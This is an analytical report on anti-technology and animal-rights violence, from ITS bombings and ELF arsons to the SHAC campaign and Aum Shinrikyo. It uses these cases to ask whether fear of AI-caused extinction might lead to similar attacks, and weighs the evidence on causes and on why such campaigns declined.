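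In August a parcel bomb injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology on the outskirts of Mexico City. Phillips (2012), in *Nanotechnology*, reported that metal pierced one man's lung and that the other, Armando Herrera Corral, suffered a burst eardrum and burns to his legs. ITS claimed the bombing in an online text the next day, and police found a charred copy of a similar text in the debris. The copy makes the attribution much stronger than a claim alone would.

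Individuals Tending Toward the Savage (ITS) feared that tiny self-copying particles would multiply out of control and form a "gray goo" that would end life on Earth, according to Reason's *Anti-Nanotech Terrorism by "Individuals Tending Toward the Savage"*. Long before the present alarm about AI, people had injured scientists partly because they feared a runaway technology would kill everyone. ITS also declared war on civilisation in general.

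Some accounts also blame ITS for killing a scientist in 2011. On 8 November that year, someone shot dead Ernesto Méndez Salinas, a biotechnology professor at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, as he drove his truck. The Mexican site Plumas Atómicas includes him in an article about the group's claimed killings, and Lubrano attributes the killing of a scientist in Mexico that year to the group. The evidence that ITS killed him is thin. A week after the shooting, Justice in Mexico (2011) reported that many people suspected a robbery and that the investigation was still open. Two drug gangs were fighting over Cuernavaca, where he died, and three of the university's professors had been killed within about a year.

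ITS's claims of responsibility are also unreliable. It has falsely claimed several murders in the United States, according to HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*. A group that wants to seem dangerous has reason to claim an unsolved killing whether or not it was involved. The Méndez Salinas killing is therefore best treated as one that ITS claimed but has not been shown to have committed.

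Kaczynski repudiated ITS in 2012. The group turned increasingly against humanity itself, gave up hope of victory and came to treat violence as an end in itself. ITS spread to other Latin American countries, and in 2017 a parcel bomb reached the home of Óscar Landerretche, the head of the Chilean mining company Codelco. Lubrano counts 48 attacks claimed by ITS and thinks the campaign has declined in recent years.

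### Anarchist attacks in Europe

In Europe, most of the violence against technology has come from insurrectionary anarchists, who favour immediate illegal attacks by small, loosely connected groups. On 7 May 2012, attackers in Genoa shot Roberto Adinolfi, the head of an Italian nuclear engineering company, in the leg. A group within the Informal Anarchist Federation claimed the attack, and in 2013 an Italian court convicted two anarchists of the shooting. Physics Today's *Scientists under attack by eco-anarchist groups* (2012) describes groups that blamed technology and civilisation for the world's problems and saw scientists as servants of capitalism.

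Few attacks by opponents of modern technology target people. In Germany, the Vulkangruppe, or "volcano group", has sabotaged railways, power lines and other infrastructure since 2011, and Lubrano counts at least 13 attacks. In 2024 the group halted production for several days at Tesla's factory in Grünheide, near Berlin. Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros.

In January 2026 an attack on power cables in Berlin cut off electricity to 45,000 homes and more than 2,000 businesses. Four hospitals also lost power, according to HSToday. The Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility and presented the attack as resistance to the fossil fuel industry and to data centres' demand for power. Attacking cables is formally property damage, but in midwinter it endangers patients and frail people at home, so the attack does not fit neatly on the fourth rung of the ladder of opposition.

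Attackers now regularly mention AI when they claim responsibility. In November 2025, anarchists set fire to a construction site for an AI data centre in Meudon, France, and justified the attack by accusing the operator of complicity in mass surveillance and the war in Gaza. Their complaint, like the one in the Berlin statement, was about what governments and companies already do with AI. By the test applied to the recent American cases, these attacks had AI-related targets but were not motivated by fear of extinction.

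### Lubrano's account of anti-technology extremism

Lubrano (2025), in *Stop the Machines*, offers the fullest attempt to explain what these attackers share. He finds three kinds of grievance in the history of resistance to technology:

- **Material:** machines threaten people's work and income. The Luddites are the classic case.
- **Ontological:** technology cuts people off from one another and from nature, and so damages their sense of who they are.
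- **Existential:** technology endangers the survival of humanity.

In his account, anti-technology extremism grew out of the existential grievance. Its followers have given up on regulation and want to eradicate modern technology through violence. He finds them among insurrectionary anarchists, ecofascists and eco-extremists such as ITS, who otherwise have little in common. The anarchists fear a "prison-society" run for a technological elite, while the ecofascists fear that machines weaken a supposed bond between race and land.

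According to Lubrano, violent opponents of modern technology have four things in common. They see technology as a "mega-machine", a single system made up of hardware and the people who run it. They want to protect something natural or human from it. They expect an imminent catastrophe to sweep away the present order, and they fight without leaders, hoping to hasten a collapse.

The mega-machine idea also explains why they attack both people and infrastructure, because engineers and executives count as parts of the machine, just as cables do. Lubrano finds that attackers who target a prominent person hope to inspire imitators, an old anarchist tactic called propaganda of the deed, while those who attack a power network hope to help bring down the system. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) suggests that AI attracts them because it touches all three grievances and has become the leading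 symbol of technological change.

The framework explains well how enemies come to share targets. It is less useful for estimating how common such violence is, and Lubrano acknowledges that nobody has built a comprehensive database of it. The term "existential" is also very broad. An anarchist who thinks surveillance is destroying what makes life human and a researcher who thinks a superintelligence will kill everyone both see an existential threat, but they disagree about what would happen and what would prevent it.

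### Whether extinction-risk belief belongs under this heading

Peaceful people who fear extinction fall outside anti-technology extremism by definition, and Lubrano himself warns against treating them as extremists. It is less obvious how to classify someone who turns violent out of that fear. The beliefs themselves differ as follows:

| Question | Anti-technology extremism | Extinction-risk belief |
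|---|---|---|
| What do people fear? | Loss of freedom, ruin of nature, domination by a technological system; sometimes extinction | The death of all or nearly all humans because of advanced AI |
| Do they think reform is possible? | No; only the collapse of the system will do | Usually yes, through research, regulation or a treaty, though many doubt it will come in time |
| Do they reject technology in general? | Yes, though some accept simple tools | Usually no; they object to a particular kind of AI |

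Some opponents of modern technology also fear that it could cause a catastrophe. ITS feared gray goo, and the fears in *325*, a British-based anarchist magazine, are closer to present worries about AI. *Back to Basics* (Lubrano, 2025) describes how the magazine's 2025 issue presents a future in which machines surpass human intelligence and humans either die out or merge with them. Its contributors were already hostile to capitalism, surveillance and industry. They wanted civilisation to collapse before superintelligence became a topic, and the prospect of extinction gave them one more reason to want it.

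Kaczynski said that any ban on a dangerous technology would eventually fail because the knowledge would remain. The same objection can be raised against a treaty banning superintelligence. Campaigners for a pause can answer that they want a halt only until people know how to build such systems safely, so the treaty would have to last until that research succeeds. Kaczynski could not give this answer because he objected to technology even when it worked as intended, and no amount of research would have made it acceptable to him.

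The third question separates them most clearly, and Fleming offers a useful way to ask it, which is to consider what a person would have to learn to change sides. A radical environmentalist might welcome new technology if it solved climate change. No such discovery would have won over Kaczynski, who accepted that planning might one day fix environmental problems and still wanted the system gone. Someone who fears extinction is more like the environmentalist, because proof that a superintelligence would reliably obey people would remove their main objection. Kaczynski would presumably have seen an obedient superintelligence as the most powerful instrument of control ever built.

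So belief in extinction risk from AI should not be classified as anti-technology extremism, and an attack motivated by that belief should not automatically be either. Lubrano lists the Altman attack among anti-technology incidents, which fits the target better than the alleged motive. A person can both believe AI may cause extinction and oppose technology in general, as the contributors to *325* seem to, but investigators would need evidence of that broader hostility before attributing it to an attacker.

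Kaczynski and the anarchists had all decided that lawful change was useless. A person who fears extinction from AI can reach the same dangerous conclusion by deciding that governments could stop the companies but never will. That belief is easier to change than Kaczynski's, because a binding law or a signed treaty would be evidence against it, whereas he had ruled out in advance that any law could help.

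## Arson at biotechnology labs and attacks on animal researchers

The people who burned laboratories and threatened animal researchers from the 1970s onwards are a closer precedent than Kaczynski for violence by someone who fears AI. They came from the fringes of the environmental and animal rights movements, which were large and mostly peaceful, and in which many people believed that a moral emergency was under way. Kaczynski had many readers but no movement behind him.

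The best-known names on this fringe are the Animal Liberation Front (ALF), which the British activist Ronnie Lee founded with 30 others in 1976, and its environmental counterpart, the Earth Liberation Front (ELF). Both were labels for small cells of friends rather than conventional organisations. The cells picked their own targets and claimed the attacks afterwards. Any group of vegetarians or vegans who followed the ALF's guidelines could act in its name, as Busher, Holbrook and Macklin explain in *The Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation*.

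*An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, 2013) reports that the attackers believed animals or the planet were in imminent danger, governments or corporations were to blame, and the political system could not or would not act. Some activists also argued that because animals can't defend themselves, people may break the law to defend them, according to CSIS's *Examining Extremism*. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could reason similarly. One difference is that the activists could point to a caged animal or a felled forest, while extinction from AI is a forecast. The ELF was closer to Kaczynski's views than the ALF was, since it favoured an end to modern civilisation, as HSToday notes.

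### Fires at two universities

On New Year's Eve 1999, Frank Ambrose and Marius Mason, then known as Marie, set fire to Agriculture Hall at Michigan State University on behalf of the ELF. They targeted a programme to develop genetically modified crops for poor countries. The ELF thought such crops harmed the natural environment. The university's researchers had received about $20 million in American aid money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Michigan State University Eco-Terrorist Gets 21 Years and 10 Months* (2009).

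The State News (2008) reported that the fire started in the office of the programme's director, Catherine Ives, and damaged two floors of one wing. It caused about $1 million of damage and injured nobody, although Mason's hair caught fire. The office held records of research on moth-resistant potatoes for poor parts of Africa, according to CropLife's *Anti-Biotech Arsonist Sentenced*. Because the pair burned an office, not a laboratory or field, they probably destroyed mostly documents rather than experiments.

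The second fire did much more harm to research, but mostly to research the attackers had not targeted. Early on 21 May 2001, an ELF firebomb wrecked Merrill Hall, part of the University of Washington's Center for Urban Horticulture in Seattle. The target was Toby Bradshaw, who studied the genetics of poplar trees. In claiming the attack, the ELF accused him of releasing mutant genes into the environment.

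Bradshaw had never released a genetically modified plant. According to a University of Washington fact sheet, his group had bred 15,000 poplar seedlings by ordinary cross-pollination since 1995. The centre did hold 80 modified poplars from a colleague in Oregon, so the arsonists were partly right about the trees, but they were wrong about his own methods and about any release. He hoped that fast-growing plantations could supply wood without logging forests. He was also helping to organise a conference on the safety of modified plants and had invited many environmental groups to it.

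University of Washington Magazine's *Urban Horticulture Center rises from the ashes after arson* describes the losses. Bradshaw's office burned, along with 22 years of books and belongings, but he had kept copies of his files elsewhere and lost no data, seeds or DNA stocks. His colleague Sarah Reichard was growing 100 cuttings of the showy stickseed, an endangered wildflower. They made up about a quarter of the species' known plants, and seven survived. The fire set her project back a year. The library closed for seven months and lost about 15% of its collection. Iowa State University's *University of Washington Ecoterrorism Incident is Subject of Talk at ISU* reports that John Wott, a horticulture professor, lost more than 30 years of teaching materials.

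The university first put the damage at $4.1 million, and later estimates reached $6 million. Bradshaw said it was "a miracle that nobody was killed." He had watched firefighters standing on a metal roof as flames came through holes in it.

### Operation Backfire

A cell that called itself "The Family" set the Seattle fire. Between 1996 and 2001 its members carried out about 20 arsons in five western states, at targets that included a slaughterhouse, ranger stations, a car dealership and a police station. The fires caused more than $40 million in losses, the largest being $12 million at the Vail ski resort in Colorado in 1998.

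The FBI called its investigation of the cell Operation Backfire. In January 2006 a grand jury in Oregon indicted 11 people on 65 counts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eleven Defendants Indicted on Domestic Terrorism Charges*. The following year a judge sentenced ten members to between about three and 13 years in prison, according to a prosecutors' statement that LawFuel republished. Prosecutors in Washington state brought separate cases over the Seattle fire. Four people were convicted and a fifth killed himself in jail, according to Fox News' *Woman gets 4 year sentence in Wash ecoterror case*. In another separate case, over the Michigan arson, Ambrose got nine years, and Mason, who had taken part in several other arsons, got nearly 22.

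Officials called these crimes terrorism, but that label now carries somewhat less weight. Wilson (2022), in *Environmental arsonist fled the country in 2005 to avoid lengthy prison sentence*, described the case of Joseph Dibee, who lived abroad for nearly 13 years before his capture in Cuba. Prosecutors asked for seven years and three months, but in 2022 Judge Ann Aiken sentenced him to the 29 months he had already served, without the extra punishment for terrorism that she had given some other members of his cell. The head of the FBI in Oregon told Wilson that it was "still terrorism". Brian Levin, who studied extremism at a California university, thought the government had overpromoted the threat. Another member of the cell, Josephine Overaker, was still at large at the time.

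### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) did much less damage to buildings than The Family but affected its target far more. Three British activists started it in 1999 to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, then the world's largest company testing products on animals for other firms. Similar campaigns had recently shut several smaller businesses that bred animals for laboratories. Ellefsen and Busher (2020) reconstructed the campaign in *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign*, using documents, trials and interviews with 20 of its organisers, most of whom had been to prison. They also spoke to the police and a Huntingdon director.

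The pressure spread outwards from the company:

1. **Its sites.** Activists held about 850 lawful demonstrations outside Huntingdon's two main British sites between 2000 and 2002.
2. **Its money.** They pressed shareholders to sell and business partners to leave. By early 2001 the company was close to collapse.
3. **Its suppliers and customers.** From 2001 the campaign put more effort into firms that did business with Huntingdon, and then into firms that did business with those firms.
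4. **People's homes.** Protesters had camped outside directors' houses from the start, but the visits became more frequent and more frightening. An industry association counted 135 of them in 2001. Some activists burned cars in driveways, threatened people's children, or wrote to neighbours with false claims that someone was a paedophile.

A supplier had far less reason than Huntingdon to put up with this, because it could drop one customer and carry on. One activist recalled that ten people disrupted a champagne reception for investors, a newspaper then reported that witnesses were terrified, and the company involved cut its ties with Huntingdon. He had an obvious interest in telling the story that way, but more than 250 companies broke with Huntingdon in total, which is consistent with his account.

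The lawful and criminal parts of the campaign depended on each other. SHAC's public organisation researched targets and published their details, which anyone could then use to write a letter or set a fire. The organisers could therefore say they had not ordered any particular crime, but evidence at their trials showed that some of them had taken part in both lawful and criminal actions.

Huntingdon survived with backing from an American investment firm in January 2001 and help from the Bank of England that July, reportedly hours before it would have gone bankrupt. SHAC never again came so close to bankrupting the company. On 1 May 2007, 700 police officers raided 32 addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium and arrested the founders and 27 other people. Prosecutors charged 15 of them with conspiracy to blackmail. The campaign announced its end in 2014.

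### The University of California researchers

In California the attackers targeted individual scientists, mostly at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In June 2006 they meant to leave a firebomb at the home of Lynn Fairbanks, who directed a centre for primate research, but got the address wrong and left it at the home of a 70-year-old neighbour, according to American Scientist's *Winners and Losers in the Animal Research Wars*. The ALF boasted of having left it at Fairbanks's home.

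That August the neuroscientist Dario Ringach emailed the ALF under the heading "You win" and promised to stop experimenting on animals. *Researcher vows to stop using animals* (Erlandson, 2006) reported that UCLA had confirmed the email. According to the ALF press office, cited by UPI (2006), he also asked the activists to remove his name from their websites and leave his family alone. An editorial in the student newspaper, *Animals vital to research* (Daily Bruin, 2006), said he stopped because he feared for himself and his family, not because he had changed his mind. He gave up work on how the brains of macaque monkeys process images. Colleagues wrote in *Discuss, don’t threaten, research* (Daily Bruin, 2006) that such research might one day lead to visual implants.

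Activists had demonstrated outside Ringach's house and given leaflets to his neighbours, but the firebomb was meant for a colleague. After it, a crowd at his door must have seemed much more dangerous. A campaign like this can drive out a researcher without attacking them if it has recently attacked one of their colleagues.

In 2007 a device under the car of Arthur Rosenbaum, a UCLA eye doctor, failed to go off. Later that year an attack on a UCLA neuroscientist caused $20,000 to $40,000 in damage, according to The Scientist's *Animal rights group targets neuroscientist*. In August 2008 a firebomb drove a biologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and his family out of their home.

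In 2009 attackers destroyed the car of David Jentsch, who also worked with monkeys at UCLA, but he continued his research. In November 2010 he was still receiving threats, and masked activists gathered outside his home twice a month to chant "murder", the Los Angeles Times reported in *UCLA researcher says he won’t be deterred by animal activists’ attacks* (2010). Ringach had stopped his own experiments but still defended such work. In 2009 he and Jentsch described the attacks in a scientific journal commentary, one of two that Scientific American covered in *Scientists targeted by opponents of animal research speak out*.

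### How often people were hurt

Several groups have counted these attacks. Two of the counts below appear in Good Authority's *Ecoterrorism* (2014), by the political scientists Sivan Hirsch-Hoefler and Cas Mudde.

| Count | What it covers | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Good Authority, United States, 1970–2007 | 1,069 crimes by radical environmental and animal rights activists | 87% attacks on facilities, 7% assaults, three acts classed as assassinations |
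| Good Authority, worldwide, 2003–2010 | 5,578 actions by radical animal rights activists | 66% vandalism, 4% arson, 1% bombs, no assassinations |
| Chermak and colleagues, United States, 1995–2010 | 239 arsons and bombings by the ELF and ALF | No deaths; more than 40% caused substantial damage |
| CSIS, United States, 1994–2021 | 82 attacks and plots by animal rights extremists | No deaths |

Property damage was far more common than injury in every count. The three "assassinations" were not necessarily three deaths, since the category describes a kind of attack and may include failed attempts. The worldwide figures come from a magazine to which activists reported their own actions. Activists who are proud of breaking windows may not report an assault that their movement would condemn, so the count probably understates violence against people.

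Injuries are also a poor measure of fear. The worldwide count includes 808 visits to people's homes, and Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde point out that even a harmless act becomes terrorism if it comes with a threat. They still classed fewer than one in ten of the crimes as terrorism, at a time when a senior FBI official had called animal rights extremism and ecoterrorism the bureau's "highest domestic terrorism investigative priority".

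### The rule against harming living beings

The ALF's guidelines required activists to take "all precautions" against harming any animal, human or otherwise. Busher and colleagues found that many activists attacked outside business hours, checked buildings for people and animals, and sometimes called off actions that looked too dangerous. The movement in Britain committed thousands of crimes over four decades but killed no one.

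But the rule repeatedly failed to prevent attacks on people. In 1982 a group calling itself the Animal Rights Militia posted letter bombs to the leaders of Britain's main political parties. In 1990 a bomb under a Bristol scientist's car reportedly injured a baby in a passing pushchair. The Justice Department, another underground group, claimed about 100 attacks in 1994 and said it wanted to injure people. One of that year's letter bombs hurt a secretary at a shipping company. In February 2001 attackers beat Brian Cass, Huntingdon's managing director, outside his home, and assaulted the company's marketing director on his doorstep.

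Activists could get around the ALF's rule against harm by using another name, which let the ALF still claim to be non-violent. Some observers thought the Animal Rights Militia and the Justice Department were little more than labels for the most violent actions, and the same activists sometimes moved between groups. Many activists also took "harm" to mean only bodily harm, so they believed the rule allowed them to burn a car in someone's driveway or threaten a family.

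The rule required precautions, but precautions don't always work. Someone who starts a fire at night can't be sure that no neighbour or firefighter will be caught in it. Busher and colleagues concluded that the absence of deaths was sometimes due more to luck than to careful planning. The Seattle fire and the bomb on the wrong doorstep in Los Angeles support this conclusion.

Other activists condemned the car bombs, and SHAC's spokeswoman condemned the beating of Cass. In 2004 a group stole the remains of a farmer's mother-in-law from her grave to make him stop breeding guinea pigs for laboratories. The farm's owners gave in, but nobody repeated the tactic, because it had disgusted the public and many activists. Activists seem to have held back for strategic reasons at least as much as moral ones. Lee once said that the ALF had avoided killing for tactical reasons, not as a matter of principle.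 If he was right about his comrades, their restraint might not have lasted once they decided that killing would work.

### Why the attacks declined

The decline began at different times in different places. According to CSIS, attacks by animal rights extremists in the United States had fallen sharply by 2004 and rose again only briefly, in 2010. Arsons and bombings by the ELF and ALF peaked at a combined 28 in 2003 and dropped in 2006. In Britain, police figures fell steadily from 2006 to 2010. In mainland Europe, serious attacks on firms linked to Huntingdon increased in 2009. RANE's *Escalating Violence from the Animal Liberation Front* (2010) described several firebombings in the United States in 2010.

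Convictions are among the best-supported ways to prevent these attacks, because a few people did so much of the damage. Chermak and colleagues found 147 links between 59 convicted offenders and their attacks, and seven offenders accounted for 65 of those links. Police made an arrest in only about a third of the attacks, so the pattern may differ among offenders who were never caught. Still, when a few arsonists are this active, jailing one cell can noticeably reduce the number of attacks nationwide.

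The Family broke up in 2001, partly because of pressure from investigators, as HSToday reported. Attacks across the country peaked in 2003. The Operation Backfire indictments came in January 2006, too late to have stopped The Family's fires. They may have frightened other people into stopping, and attacks did drop that year, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the indictments were the cause.

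Informants helped secure the convictions. *Man charged in 1999 arson sentenced to 9 years in prison* (The State News, 2008) reported that Ambrose worked for the FBI from August 2007 and travelled to other states to record conversations with suspects. Two participants in the Seattle fire testified against a third. In 2010 Walter Bond, an ALF arsonist, confessed to an informant. CSIS argues that heavier penalties made activists readier to betray their cells. Fear of betrayal may also have discouraged people from joining. Nobody has measured that effect, but it would matter a great deal in a movement that recruited through friends.

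The evidence that new laws reduce attacks is mixed. *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups* (Carson 2010) found that these activists responded to legislation that increased the legal consequences of their actions, but not to the official response to high-profile attacks. The best-known US law, the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, covers people who set out to damage or interfere with a business or institution that uses animals, and it raised the maximum sentence to 20 years. Congress passed it late in 2006, after most of that year's drop in attacks, so it cannot have started the decline. It also did not protect car dealerships and new houses, which made up about 65% of the ELF's targets. An earlier law against attacks on animal enterprises had been in force throughout the worst years. The 2006 Act may have helped keep the number of attacks low afterwards.

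British laws fit the timing of the decline better. Companies used the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 to obtain injunctions that kept protesters away from their premises and staff. Later laws widened police powers and let courts ban convicted activists from approaching particular firms. The Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 targeted SHAC's method by making it a crime to use certain illegal acts or threats to make someone stop doing business with an animal research organisation. Recorded protests and attacks began to fall the next year. Injunctions, new offences and better policing came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

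Ellefsen and Busher found that the crackdown weakened the public campaign but pushed some underground activists towards more serious attacks. One former SHAC activist said the reasoning was that if shouting outside a laboratory got people arrested, they might as well do something more militant. The police eventually wore the campaign down, but restricting lawful protest seems to have made the violence worse for a time.

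Public support for researchers is the weakest of the explanations. In Britain a group called Pro-Test campaigned in favour of animal research, and the Washington state legislature paid to rebuild Merrill Hall in Seattle. Such support may help scientists keep working, and so deny attackers what they want. But there is no good evidence that it reduced the number of attacks, and Jentsch was still getting threats in 2010 after speaking out in 2009.

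Changes inside the movement probably explain why it did not become more violent as it shrank. Failing movements often produce splinter groups that turn to worse violence, and some SHAC activists wanted to go fully underground. Most instead sought public support by promoting veganism and openly rescuing animals. By then, younger activists with no history in the underground had more influence, and the wider animal rights movement was heavily criticising SHAC. Policing also contributed, since one former organiser put much of the change down to "massive blatant fear" of prison. Such fear gives people a reason to stop, but it does not explain why hardly any of the most committed activists turned to worse violence. Ellefsen and Busher suggest that these activists had placed their hopes in a public campaign. Without one, a few people acting in secret had no realistic chance of closing Huntingdon.

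## When beliefs about the end of the world lead to violence

Unlike the animal rights activists, people who fear extinction from AI are reacting to a forecast, and scholars of religion have studied such expectations the longest. Much of their work concerns millennialism, the belief that the present world will soon give way to a collective salvation. Apocalyptic belief is the broader expectation that the world as we know it will soon end, for religious or secular reasons, with or without salvation afterwards. Most people who have held either belief never hurt anyone.

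### Three accounts of apocalyptic violence

In *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, Wessinger (2024) sorts millennial groups that became involved in violence into three types. The first is the assaulted group, which outsiders attack because they see it as a threat. The second is the fragile group, which turns violent when internal troubles and outside pressure together endanger the goal its members care about most. The third is the revolutionary group, which fights to bring about the new world. Wessinger thinks this type can do the most harm.

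A group can move between types. In Wessinger's account, the Branch Davidians, a Christian community near Waco, Texas, began as an assaulted group. In February 1993 federal agents raided their home over suspected illegal weapons, and four agents and six Davidians died. During the 51-day siege that followed, negotiators persuaded 35 people to leave. But each time adults came out, the FBI's tactical team punished those still inside, for example by cutting off the electricity, which discouraged others from leaving. On 19 April the FBI attacked with tanks and tear gas, a fire broke out and 76 people died. Wessinger thinks the Davidians probably became a fragile group in their last minutes and chose to die rather than see their leader's prophecies fail. She puts more blame on the FBI than did a government-appointed special counsel, who in 2000 held the leader and some of his followers responsible.

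Wessinger once expected movements that believe in progress to be peaceful. She changed her mind after other scholars described Mao's Great Leap Forward, the Khmer Rouge and Nazi Germany as millennial movements of that kind. A movement can therefore become violent without a pessimistic view of the future. She finds that both optimistic and pessimistic revolutionaries share a "radical dualism" that divides the world into good people and their enemies. But a category that includes Mao's industrial policy is very broad and may describe utopian politics in general.

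Mark Juergensmeyer, a sociologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studies how believers justify violence. He argues that many of them see themselves as soldiers in a "cosmic war" between good and evil. In *Cosmic war on a global scale*, a 2010 interview for the Social Science Research Council, he attributed violence to social, political and economic causes rather than to religion, and said believers use the image of cosmic war to give that violence meaning. He thinks Marxists had a secular equivalent of this image.

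That image can make people patient. A Hamas leader told Juergensmeyer that suicide bombing might not succeed until his great-grandchildren's time, but that his side could not lose because this was God's war. In a passage quoted in The Christian Century, Juergensmeyer likewise describes the righteous as certain to win in the end. People who fear extinction from AI have no such assurance, and some expect to lose soon, which gives them more reason to hurry.

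Juergensmeyer thinks the American "war on terror" confirmed its enemies' picture of the world. He contrasts it with the Sikh insurgency in India, which collapsed after about a decade. The police pressed hard throughout, but he attributes the collapse to villagers who stopped supporting the militants. *Religious Violence* (2012) faults his best-known book for reinforcing the impression that religious violence is everywhere, and for putting three very different men on its cover as examples.

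One of the three was Shoko Asahara. Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist who had previously researched Nazi doctors and Hiroshima survivors, studied Asahara's group. He was interested in the rare groups that try to bring about the end of the world they foresee.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Asahara, a partially blind former yoga teacher, founded Aum Shinrikyo in Japan in 1987. He combined Buddhism, Hinduism and Christianity, and claimed that the god Shiva had commanded him to lead an army of light against darkness. He prophesied a third world war, after which his followers would lead a purified world.

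Lifton described Aum in an interview with Shainberg for the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle* while Asahara was on trial. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, fewer than 3,000 of whom lived full-time in its isolated communities. Intense meditation, breathing exercises and later LSD gave members visions and a feeling of enormous energy, which they credited to their guru. Asahara taught that bad karma doomed everyone who did not follow him, so a member who condemned him would have been giving up their only hope of salvation.

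The same doctrine made murder look compassionate, because Asahara reinterpreted a Tibetan practice for the moment of death to mean that a guru could order a killing for the victim's spiritual benefit.

In 1989 Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was exposing the group's crimes, along with his wife and baby son. Many of Aum's own members also disappeared. Lifton said the group might have killed as many as a hundred people in total, but nobody knew. In 1994 Aum released sarin, a nerve agent, in the town of Matsumoto and killed seven people. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway. The Japan Times' *An unnerving glance into the abyss* (1999) put the toll at 12 dead and nearly 6,000 injured, and later counts of the dead are slightly higher. Most ordinary members had known nothing about the weapons. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

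Accounts differ on why Asahara stopped waiting for the end of the world and tried to cause it. According to the wiki article *Aum Shinrikyo*, he wanted to prevent the apocalypse until 1990, when every candidate he put up for the Japanese parliament lost. The defeat may have made him more ambitious, but it can't have started the violence, because Aum members had already killed the Sakamoto family.

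A more common explanation is that conflict with outsiders, such as parents who accused Aum of brainwashing their children, made an ordinary new religion violent. Lifton thought Asahara had been paranoid and megalomaniacal from the start, and that he broke down when outsiders threatened his control. Lifton told Shainberg that Aum improvised the subway attack after hearing that a police raid was coming. But Aum had already planned a much larger attack for that November, which Asahara hoped would set off the world war he had prophesied. The expected raid therefore explains the timing of the subway attack better than it explains why Aum wanted to kill huge numbers of people.

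Lifton may have given Asahara's personality too much weight. Radicalisation Research's *Destroying the world to save It*, a summary of his 1999 book, notes that he did little to analyse how Aum's history affected its activities.

### Movements that expected the end and stayed peaceful

William Miller, a Baptist farmer in New York State, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843. Tens of thousands of Americans believed him, and when the time passed, many of these Millerites settled on 22 October 1844. Some left their crops in the fields. Newspapers mocked them, churches expelled them and mobs broke up their meetings. When that date also passed, many gave up the belief, while others founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church. The Branch Davidians descend from an offshoot of that church, so very similar ideas about prophecy have had both peaceful and deadly histories.

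The Millerites expected Christ to do everything, so they had no reason to fight. Most also lived at home among neighbours who disagreed with them, and Miller had no power to give them orders.

A leader with more authority can end a movement. Annie Besant, the British president of the Theosophical Society, taught her followers that a "World Teacher" would speak through a young Indian, J. Krishnamurti. Thousands joined the Order of the Star to await him. Wessinger recounts that Krishnamurti dissolved the order in 1929, in Besant's presence.

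Other believers think they can stop the catastrophe, a pattern Wessinger calls "avertive apocalypticism". Most of her examples are harmless. The Baysiders, a Catholic group in New York, prayed the rosary, and members of the Church Universal and Triumphant chanted. But she also includes the Nazis, who believed that Jews would destroy Germany unless Germans killed them first. People who hope to prevent a disaster may therefore resort to violence.

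Secular fears of the end have reached far more people. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor describes a succession of these fears since 1918, including aerial bombing, nuclear fallout, famine, pollution and global warming. He says people usually respond with anxiety, donations and decisions not to have children. Fear of another world war also drew people into disarmament campaigns, and governments agreed to limit their warships. He thinks people lose interest in a predicted catastrophe if it hasn't happened after 20 or 30 years.

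Landau-Taylor is a sceptic, and he treats these cases as more alike than they are. By his own account, pollution became less frightening partly because governments made industry clean up, which was a success for the people who had warned about it. He also doesn't study violence. Still, many millions of people feared nuclear annihilation during the Cold War, and attacks on the scientists who designed the weapons were extremely rare. Extinction Rebellion, a climate group founded in Britain in 2018, blocked roads but committed itself to non-violence. The Earth Liberation Front's arsons show that fear for the planet can lead to serious crime, but very few environmentalists took part.

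### Conditions that recur in violent groups

Five conditions recur in accounts of violent groups: isolation, a single authority, a named enemy, a deadline, and outside pressure. The comparison with the Millerites suggests a sixth, a doctrine that gives believers a violent role.

| Condition | Aum Shinrikyo | Millerites |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Core members lived in closed communities | Most lived at home among non-believers |
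| Single authority | Asahara claimed power over members' future lives | Miller could persuade but not command |
| Named enemy | Critics first, and eventually everyone outside | Sinners, whom God would judge |
| Deadline | Armageddon in the late 1990s | 22 October 1844 |
| Outside pressure | Parents, journalists and police | Mockery, expulsion and mobs |
| Violent role for believers | Yes | No |

Both movements had a deadline and outside pressure, so those two conditions together are not enough to produce violence. The other four conditions distinguish the movements better, but two cases a century and a half apart are too little evidence to tell which of the four matters most.

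Wessinger drew her three types from cases in which violence had already happened. Such cases can show how violence develops, but not how often a condition leads to it, and studying more of them would not change that. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine out of ten violent groups were isolated, and so were 500 out of 1,000 peaceful ones. Isolation could look like an alarming sign even though fewer than 2% of isolated groups were violent. The real share of peaceful groups that are isolated is unknown, because few people study groups that wait peacefully for the end and then disperse. Many monasteries combine isolation with obedience to one person and harm nobody.

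A historian who knows that a group turned violent will find warning signs in its past. The conditions linked to violence also cause one another, since outside pressure can isolate a group and isolation can strengthen its leader. These conditions are reasons to look more closely at a particular group, but they are poor grounds for predicting what it will do.

### Whether extinction-risk belief is apocalyptic

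Religious stories about the end of the world tend to have six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue and a paradise. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) argues that all six appear in talk about AI. In this comparison, unemployment is the time of suffering, a hostile superintelligence resembles the Antichrist, and the researchers who might make AI safe are the few who can save everyone.

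The fit arises partly from combining two groups, people who fear extinction and technological optimists. The idea of a paradise comes mostly from optimists such as Ray Kurzweil, who hope to leave the human body behind. A person can fear extinction without expecting a paradise or thinking the present world corrupt. The six stages are also loose enough to fit many ordinary accounts of people foreseeing and overcoming a danger.

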